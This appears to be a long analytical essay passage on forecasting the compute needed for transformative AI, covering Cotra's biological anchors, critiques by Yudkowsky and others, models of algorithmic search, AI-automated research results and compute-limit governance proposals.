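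A sceptic in another online debate objected to a forecast that algorithms for language models would become 100,000 times more efficient by 2027. The sceptic argued that not knowing a lower bound on compute is very different from having reason to think such a saving is achievable. Algorithms for few textbook problems have improved that much, and neural networks already rely on matrix multiplication, which mathematicians have studied for decades. Further progress may also be hard if so much money has produced only the progress seen so far.

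The sceptic is right that the lack of a lower bound is hardly evidence of a large saving. The sceptic's other arguments are mostly about what savings people can find and how soon. Disappointing results from heavy spending are good evidence that savings are hard to find, but weaker evidence that they don't exist. The matrix multiplication argument is weaker still, because mixture-of-experts models and lookup tables save compute by doing fewer multiplications, without needing a faster way to multiply.

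Anyone who expects a 100,000-fold saving therefore needs positive evidence for it. Past progress is one source, but a learner that already manages with much less compute would be stronger evidence, which is why so many of these estimates start from the brain.

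## What do evolution and the human brain show about the compute needed for general AI?

Forecasters can count the compute behind human intelligence in two ways, each of which gives an anchor, a starting figure that they then adjust. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to adulthood. The evolution anchor is the computation all animal brains did while evolution was producing the human brain.

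Cotra (2020) worked out both in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Yudkowsky's dialogue is largely an attack on her report. TAI, or transformative AI, is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute developers would need to train TAI with the methods of 2020 and whatever improvements a few more years of work could bring.

### Two sums

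For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and that people reach their most productive age after about a billion seconds, or 32 years:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, she multiplied three rough numbers. Neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, or on the order of 10^16 seconds. She took the average ancestor to be about as small as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at any time. A nematode performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, since one well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. This gives

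10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Large brains add less to the total than you might expect. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. People also didn't exist for almost all of those 600 million years.

The 10^43 in the 2021 debate comes from the older estimate that Yudkowsky recalled. Ten times as many worms, each doing ten times as much computation, would raise 10^41 to 10^43, and the population estimate Cotra used already ranges from 10^20 to 10^22. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) rechecked the inputs and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, but warned that some inputs could be off by many orders of magnitude. Reviews also differ on evolution's total. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives 10^43, and his follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10^45.

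Choosing 10^41 or 10^43 as the upper limit makes little difference to the chance that 10^33 operations are enough. Under the log-uniform rule, with a lower limit of 10^23, that chance is 56% for 10^41 and 50% for 10^43.

The gap between the two anchors matters far more. Evolution used 10^17 times as much compute as a childhood. Epoch AI points out that there is no single obvious answer to how much compute "trained" the human brain, which is why Cotra considered six possible answers.

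### Between the anchors

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor by a factor of about 1,000, mainly because the AI models of the time needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn. She then assigned less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since nobody had built transformative AI with them.

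She left the evolution anchor at 10^41. She thought people could easily improve on evolution, but also that her sum might leave something out.

Four other hypotheses lie between the two. Three assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, trained much as developers trained networks in 2020. They differ in the horizon, which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The horizon is seconds or minutes in the first, hours or days in the second, and months or years in the third. The fourth, the genome hypothesis, assumes that the amount of long-horizon experience depends on the size of the human genome.

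Cotra also let each requirement fall as algorithms improve, but only down to a limit.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Median FLOP in 2020 | Halving time | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
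| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough. The three hypotheses with the lowest medians together have 35% of the probability, so Cotra gave 2020 methods very roughly a one in three chance of succeeding with 10^33 FLOP. The chance that some method, known in 2020 or not, could do it must be at least as high.

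If the evolution requirement halved every two years until 2100, it would fall by 12 orders of magnitude, to about 10^29. Cotra capped the fall at five orders of magnitude, which would take about 33 years at that rate. She offered her limits as judgments about how much people would improve their methods, and they are not lower bounds on the compute needed. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

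These limits now look too tight. At the commonly cited rate, the compute needed falls threefold each year, which amounts to two orders of magnitude in about four years and three in just over six. Four of the six hypotheses would therefore have reached their limits by late 2026. This comparison is inexact because researchers measure the threefold rate on things that models can already do, and progress towards transformative AI might be slower.

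### A bound or a central estimate?

Cotra argues that by the time somebody can afford one workable route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. Her case for the framework therefore doesn't require anyone to re-run evolution or train the particular networks she describes. The cost of the route becomes an upper limit, which suggests that her dates are too late. But she also saw reasons why they might be too early, such as a shortage of suitable data or delays from regulation, so she treated them as a rough central estimate.

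Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, prefers to treat biological anchors as a ceiling on the compute needed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. Even the report's high-end compute requirements will probably become affordable this century, which gives people who think advanced AI is nowhere close a reason to reconsider.

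Karnofsky's reading, which treats the estimates as a ceiling, needs fewer assumptions than treating them as central estimates. A ceiling only requires that at least one of the routes on Cotra's list work. A central estimate also requires that the most efficient method people find need about as much compute as those routes, and nothing about brains or worms shows that it will. But a ceiling doesn't give the probability of any particular saving, which has to come from another source, such as the log-uniform rule or the record of past algorithms.

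### Would the known route work at all?

Yudkowsky disputes the ceiling, arguing that Cotra and Karnofsky don't know whether any amount of compute would let their proposed design produce human-level intelligence. In 2021 he guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level".

Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either. He thought something not too far from it would be a strong contender, given decades of improvement and enough compute to use wastefully.

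The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the largest runs of 2025 took about a thousand times more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the relationship between compute and performance has mostly held over that range, and that no new kind of AI has replaced neural networks. Developers have also changed the design, improved the data and trained models to reason at length before answering, so this isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess. Still, the general approach has got much further, and he had offered the guess as a reason to doubt that it would.

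If general AI needs as much compute as a ceiling of 10^34 or 10^38 allows, the approach must keep working for another eight or twelve orders of magnitude. Its success over three orders of magnitude should make a forecaster more confident that it will, but isn't conclusive.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky also argues that AI will use compute so differently from a brain that the brain's total can't be used to estimate how much AI will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he says, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would have 20 watts available. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* illustrates the same objection with eyes and telescopes, which both form images with lenses but differ by orders of magnitude in almost every other respect.

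Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate of the human brain's computing power, by about 2010, and that this would bring human-level AI. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

The comparison is convincing against using the brain to predict a date, but less so against using it to set an upper bound. The brain proves that 20 watts is enough to run a human-level mind. This was also true in 1950, but it was useless to forecasters then because nobody knew how to build such a mind. So a bound's usefulness depends on how much someone must understand before they can use the method behind it. The lifetime anchor has the same weakness, since nobody can write down the brain's learning algorithm. The evolution anchor was supposed to avoid this weakness, because blind variation and selection can work without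 anyone understanding the result.

### How efficient is the brain?

If the brain were close to the best possible design, the lifetime anchor would be close to the minimum compute needed for general AI. Yudkowsky is confident that the brain isn't close to the best design, and that a sufficiently skilled designer could build an equally capable mind with less than a hundredth of the brain's compute.

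One limit on the brain is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can reproduce a thousand simultaneous operations by doing them in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't always do the same for a thousand operations that depend on each other. A designer who can use long sequences of steps therefore has every option the brain has, plus others.

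This shows that, other things being equal, general AI needs no more compute on a digital computer than on a machine built like a brain. How much less it might need depends on how much of intelligence benefits from long chains of steps, and today's neural networks do most of their computation in parallel.

Another reason is precision. Neurons are noisy, and an exact 16-bit adder built from them would need more connections than the same adder on a chip needs transistors. This matters a lot for arithmetic but perhaps very little for recognising a face.

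Yudkowsky's best-known reason for thinking the brain is inefficient comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than this limit allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions across their membranes after each signal. By contrast, ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use for energy, may be close to perfectly efficient, and it has had more than 1.5 billion years to improve. Neurons are much younger, and whatever gives people general intelligence is younger still, so Yudkowsky expects that to be inefficient too.

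Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the minimum of 3 × 10^-21 joules ignores the energy needed to make a switch reliable and to send signals along wires. He thinks the brain is near the practical limit for its energy budget once these are included.

But this dispute is about the energy used per operation, while the minimum compute is a number of operations. Even if Cannell is right that every operation in the brain uses as little energy as possible, the brain could still run an algorithm that needs a thousand times more operations than necessary. If Yudkowsky is right that the brain uses much more energy per operation than it needs to, a perfect chip would run the same algorithm with much less electricity but the same number of operations.

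So only Yudkowsky's argument about age bears on the number of operations. It gives a good reason to doubt that evolution found the best possible algorithm for general intelligence in the short time it had, but it doesn't indicate whether the best algorithm would need 3, 100 or a million times fewer operations than the brain. Karnofsky said he wouldn't bet on AI software that is over 100 times as efficient as the brain if AI arrives in the coming decades, though he was talking about what people will build, not what is possible in principle. Both could be right if such software is possible but hard to find.

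### Is evolution's compute really enough?

Cotra's total includes only the computation done inside brains. A simulation of evolution would also need compute to model bodies, food, predators and weather. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, doesn't dispute the total for brains but is concerned that simulating the environment might take much more compute, in which case 10^41 FLOP would not be enough to re-run evolution. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also questions whether the figure is an upper bound.

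One participant in the discussion of this objection tried to estimate how much compute the simulation would need. If it used roughly as much compute as the brains, there would be about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each human-sized creature, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics in real time. The participant also wouldn't be surprised if clever shortcuts reduced the compute needed by a factor of a million.

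Giving the environment as much compute as the brain works for creatures with large brains, but nearly all the compute in Cotra's sum comes from worms. A worm's brain gets 10^4 FLOP per second, so its surroundings would also get only 10^4. If simulating the soil, chemicals and other worms around it took a million FLOP per second, the total would rise to 10^43, and if it took ten billion, to 10^47. Cotra also mentions that simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems.

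Intelligence might also have evolved on Earth by luck. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rarely that happens, so its evolution here proves that it is possible but is little evidence of how often it would happen again. If only one re-run of evolution in a thousand produced intelligence, the expected compute would be a thousand times higher.

However, a search for general AI would not need to repeat evolution's waste. Cotra points out that the size of a wild population depends on the food supply, not on how many animals are required for evolution to work. An animal's survival also depends heavily on luck, while a researcher could test directly for the abilities they wanted. The search could also start from something more capable than a worm.

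Existing AI suggests that savings of this kind are large. By Cotra's figures, evolution performed 10^25 FLOP every second. AlphaStar's training run took about 10^23 FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution, and the largest runs of 2025 took about ten seconds' worth. The 2025 runs produced systems that write essays and computer programs, whereas methods only as efficient as evolution should have produced something like the earliest animals with neurons. These systems learned from what people had written and done, so they didn't start where evolution did. But for abilities that animals also had to evolve, such as recognising objects, developers need much less compute than evolution did.

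Cotra put the chance that 2020 methods would need more compute than the evolution anchor at about 10%, and said she could understand someone saying 25% but not 50%. Her estimate assumes developers already have the data and environments they need, so it doesn't answer Sempere's objection. It also rests partly on what neural networks could do with that much compute. Someone with 10^41 FLOP could use it to train an enormous network, and Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something needing less compute, would be enough. So 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable soft upper bound for AI in general, but a poor one for literally re-running evolution.

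### Is one lifetime enough?

The lifetime anchor has the opposite problem, because it counts the learning of a single brain but leaves out the evolution that produced the brain. Every newborn inherits an arrangement of neurons, rules for changing the connections between them, and drives such as curiosity. A developer without these would have to get them some other way.

The genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on. It has about three billion base pairs, each storing two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. An adult brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from experience and from general rules of growth. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so genome size can't explain the difference between the two species.

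But a short message can take an enormous amount of compute to find. A hidden parity over 1,000 bits takes only 1,000 bits to write down, but when some of the labels are wrong, the known methods for finding it are too slow to be practical. The size of the genome is consistent with two possibilities. The brain's learning rules might be so hard to find that only a search on the scale of evolution could find them, or they might be a few fairly simple ideas that researchers could work out by studying brains and thinking.

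Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5% weight, partly because of what companies could already afford. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and many companies could have paid for a run 10 or 1,000 times larger. If a run of that size were enough for transformative AI, she would have expected one of them to have built it already, or at least to be earning far more from AI.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches brain-like AI, answers that an algorithm can need little compute to run and still be unknown. He envisions people designing a system's learning algorithm, as evolution did for the brain, and then training the system once from scratch, as a child learns. If nobody knows the algorithm, no company can build the system, even if training it would cost little.

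He is right that a lack of success with known methods is poor evidence about unknown ones. But Cotra was asking about the methods of 2020 and a few years of further effort, and her argument still holds for that question. So 5% can be a sensible figure for her hypothesis even if a method that needs only 10^24 FLOP very probably exists.

Byrnes guesses, with wide error bars, that something like one consumer gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He argues that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and write ordinary code to do the same thing. That code may need far fewer operations than simulating every neuron in the circuit.

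A card that performs about 10^14 FLOP per second would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a billion seconds. That is a tenth of the lifetime anchor and a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Nobody has built such a system, so the guess depends on a theory of how the brain learns, and that theory may be wrong. But even if Byrnes underestimated the number of operations by a factor of a thousand, the method would need no more compute than developers have already used.

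The lifetime anchor is therefore good evidence that training a human-level mind can take relatively little compute once somebody has the right learning algorithm. But finding that algorithm may also take a great deal of compute, so the anchor isn't an upper bound on the total.

### How the estimates look in 2026

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges this about twenty years too late, although most of the reasoning behind it held up. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Alexander cites an Epoch AI estimate that they became three times as efficient each year.

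He combines this with growth in hardware and spending to get effective compute, which is the compute available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected 3.6. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, covering that distance takes about 22 years at the expected rate, until 2042, and about 12 years at the higher rate, until 2032. Davidson's more detailed model, which included AI speeding up its own development, originally gave 2043 and gives 2030 with the corrected growth rates.

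A blogger known as Nostalgebraist criticized Cotra early on for basing her estimate of algorithmic progress on a single study of image recognition, though his main complaint was that her forecast depended on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that she was overconfident because she used one fixed rate instead of a range. His own median date for human-level AI became 2030 or earlier.

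Alexander reports that discarding every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The report's successes are therefore not evidence that the evolution anchor is right. That anchor had a probability of 10% and a compute requirement far beyond any budget before the second half of the century, so it had almost no effect on the predictions that people can check so far.

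Training runs have tested the lifetime hypothesis more directly. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times as much compute as the unadjusted lifetime anchor. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, that run is equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28. In 2026, Alexander still considered human-level AI to be in the future. The lifetime hypothesis gave better than even odds that this much compute would be enough, so a forecaster who accepts Alexander's judgment should roughly halve the odds they give the hypothesis. This update applies only to methods descended from those of 2020, so it hardly affects Byrnes's claim, which is about an algorithm that nobody has tried.

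## If a cheaper algorithm exists, what does it take to find it?

Suppose some method could produce human-level AI with 10^23 operations, but the only known method is to re-run evolution, which would take 10^43. How soon people find the better method depends on how many worse ones they try first and how much compute each trial takes.

### Drawing methods at random

In a simple model of research, each attempt draws a method at random from a fixed collection, and researchers keep the most efficient one found so far. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) credits this idea to Muth, who used it to explain why production costs fall with experience.

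The table shows the average result for two collections of methods. In the first, the methods are spread evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 10^43 operations. In the second, they are spread evenly across the number of operations up to 10^43, so nine in ten need more than 10^42.

| Attempts | Best so far, even across orders of magnitude | Best so far, even across operations |
|---|---|---|
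| 1 | 10^33 | 5 × 10^42 |
| 9 | 10^25 | 10^42 |
| 99 | 10^23.2 | 10^41 |
| 999 | 10^23.02 | 10^40 |

In the first collection, nine attempts reduce the compute required by 18 orders of magnitude, but going from 99 attempts to 999 reduces it by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. In the second, each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many attempts as people have already made, and reaching 10^33 takes about ten billion attempts.

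Although the first collection looks like the log-uniform rule, the rule spreads a forecaster's uncertainty about the minimum compute, while the model depends on which methods researchers actually try. Someone could think there is an even chance that a 10^33 method exists and still believe that nearly everything people try will need more than 10^42.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that after a large number of attempts, K, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever continuous distribution the attempts are drawn from. The same reasoning applies to weather records. If the climate is stable, today is as likely as any other of the last thousand days to be the hottest, so the chance of a record is one in a thousand. The shape of the distribution determines only how much a successful attempt saves.

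McNerney and colleagues describe the shape with a number γ, which is larger when low-cost methods are harder to find. The chance that an attempt cuts the original cost by at least a factor of S is about 1/S^γ, so finding such a method takes about S^γ attempts. Cutting the cost by a factor of ten billion takes about ten attempts if γ is 0.1, 10^10 if γ is 1, as in the second collection, and 10^20 if γ is 2.

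Finding a more efficient algorithm is harder if the parts of a method depend on each other. If changing one part also affects how well two others work, the change has to work for all three at once, and the number of attempts rises from S^γ to roughly S^(3γ). With γ at 1, even a tenfold saving then takes about a thousand attempts.

Researchers are unlikely to run out of things to try. If a developer can include or leave out each of thirty known techniques, there are about a billion possible combinations, and a thirty-first technique doubles that number. Jones shows that progress can stay steady if researchers evaluate all the combinations as their number grows rapidly. But in AI each evaluation takes compute, and most combinations are presumably useless.

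The lottery model also assumes that researchers learn nothing from earlier draws. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, made this assumption for simplicity, but noted that successful research could create general knowledge that improves later draws. A recent experiment supports this. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, asked a language model for ways to train a small model better and tested them automatically. When the language model saw the results of earlier batches, it found clearly better ideas than in the same number of independent tries. The lottery model therefore underestimates progress in research that gives useful feedback. It is more accurate for codebreaking, where a near miss looks like any other failure, and for Levin's universal search, which runs programs without learning from their failures.

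### The compute behind past innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in the main training runs of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The innovations include the Transformer, methods for splitting text into pieces, and ways of dividing work among many chips. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original publication, including those trained only for comparison. He also estimated the speed of the hardware.

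The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The most compute-intensive innovation, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. The shares below come from counting the entries in his catalogue.

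| Cap on total compute per innovation | Innovations within the cap |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 (100%) |

Barnett also estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers could have used no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. This limit mainly excludes methods for dividing work among chips, which need many chips at once but only briefly. The estimate is rougher than the one for total compute because hardware figures are missing for 13 of the innovations.

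These shares could be too high or too low. The catalogue includes only published experiments, and researchers may have used far more compute on failures, which would be most attempts under the lottery model. It also leaves out earlier research that an innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, and everything companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The count also treats every innovation as equally important, although the Transformer probably saved more compute than most of the others combined.

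Good ideas can also be hard to recognise in small experiments. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a researcher limited to small experiments would have seen only a fraction of it. Other ideas make small models worse. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two sizes with and without various innovations. The innovations they expected to help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5 times. The ones they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and roughly broke even in the larger ones, so someone who tested them only at the smaller size would have discarded them. But the experiment didn't reach a scale where these innovations showed a net benefit, so the expected gain at large scale is an extrapolation.

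### What a demonstration changes

Seeing a system do a task changes how people interpret failure. Suppose a team is 50% confident that a task is possible, and thinks each attempt would have a 10% chance of success if it is. After 20 failures, the team should be only 11% confident and may well give up. If somebody else has done the task, the team knows that the task is possible and that its own methods are at fault. It still doesn't know that a method using less compute exists, but it has a better reason to keep looking.

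Researchers can also copy a working system, remove or replace one component at a time, and measure the effect, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer. In terms of the model, they are then drawing from variations on a method that works rather than from all possible methods.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much developers can borrow from others' work. Sanderson and colleagues compare it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released about five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well after 2.8 million chip-hours of training, against 30.8 million for the Meta model. Chip-hours are an imperfect measure of compute here because the chips differed, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. But DeepSeek had published two of its main design changes before Llama 3.1 appeared, so it can't have learned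 them from that model. This is better evidence for the value of published techniques than for the value of seeing one particular system succeed.

A demonstration also attracts people and money. Ten times as many attempts would bring another tenfold saving in the second collection above, but would save almost nothing in the first once researchers are close to the minimum. The extra people may duplicate each other's work, or they may all refine the demonstrated method and neglect better ones, as happened for decades with matrix multiplication.

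The estimate for re-running evolution is much less helpful because, although researchers can study brains, it doesn't come with a program that anyone can run, shrink or modify. So the fast compute savings that follow a new AI model are a poor guide to how quickly people could improve on evolution's method.

### AI systems that search for savings

AI systems can now make some of the attempts to find a cheaper algorithm. Most of the largest claims about what they can do come from the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. These figures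 don't measure how much compute the systems' discoveries save.

Weco AI, which develops research agents, reports a more direct test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The company let an agent rewrite its own code and kept the versions that did best on hidden tests. In eight days the agent found seven successive improvements, including a better way of choosing what to try next. This is also a developer's claim about its own system, and it concerns how efficiently the agent does research, not how much compute is needed to train a model.

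Si and colleagues at Stanford ran an experiment that is closer to an outside check, since they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One task, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, started with a basic program that took 35.9 minutes. The best AI system reduced this to 19.7 minutes after trying up to 80 ideas in each of ten rounds. The human record was 2.1 minutes. Two of the three models tested soon stopped finding improvements. On a second task, improving a small model's mathematical reasoning, the best AI result was 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best result from students on a Stanford course.

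Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But diminishing returns also appear in *AutoScientists* (2026), which tested teams of AI agents on a similar task. Fifty experiments had reduced a small model's prediction error from 0.998 to 0.9777. Starting from there, the team ran 93 more and reduced it to 0.9730, while a single agent found no improvement in 100. One of the team's seven accepted changes only corrected the starting score for random variation.

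More attempts could compensate for the falling success rate. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe this balance with a number, r. If r is above 1, each improvement enlarges the automated workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimate r at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If we use total research effort as a proxy for the number of attempts, r corresponds roughly to 1/γ in the lottery model, and a tenfold saving would take about three to seven times all the effort so far. The estimates are very uncertain, and they describe past research, in which compute for experiments was also growing.

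### Limits on training compute

If developers keep finding ways to train the same systems with less compute, a fixed legal limit on training compute will prevent less each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and put all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. It cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same capability, and developers could eventually train dangerous systems on groups of chips too small to monitor. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become infeasible if, for instance, one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a system.

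Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP today and the legal limit is 10^25. Training it would become legal in 4.2 years if the compute required falls threefold each year, or in 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold each year. A graphics card that performs 10^14 FLOP per second could train the system within a year once the requirement reaches about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take 11.5 years at the slower rate and about 3 years at the faster one.

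The higher rate is probably wrong for this purpose, because it measures catch-up progress, which benefits from an earlier demonstration. If the limit worked, nobody would have trained the dangerous system, and there would be nothing to copy. A single violation could change this, especially if the violator published the model.

Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back development for more than a few months. One proposal is to track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. This is easier because relatively few people can advance the state of the art, but secret government programmes would be hard to rule out. If AI systems could do the research, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less.

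A limit on compute might slow research into more efficient algorithms, even without a separate rule restricting that research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithms as improving more slowly when developers have less compute for experiments. But it assumes that experiments are the main constraint, partly to keep the mathematics simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that the effect depends on how well more capable AI researchers can substitute for experiments. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

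The catalogue of 36 innovations suggests that the limit would have to be strict. None of them used as much as 10^24 FLOP, so a ban on individual runs above 10^25 FLOP would have allowed all the published experiments. Barnett found that among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a given limit would exclude more innovations over time. Some of this growth may have occurred because researchers had more compute available, rather than because they needed it.

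Under a compute limit, developers could also miss savings that appear only at larger scales. This is a good reason to expect slower progress under a very low limit, such as the compute used to train GPT-2. It is a much weaker reason under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because the large savings that Gundlach and colleagues estimated already appear at about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of that limit.
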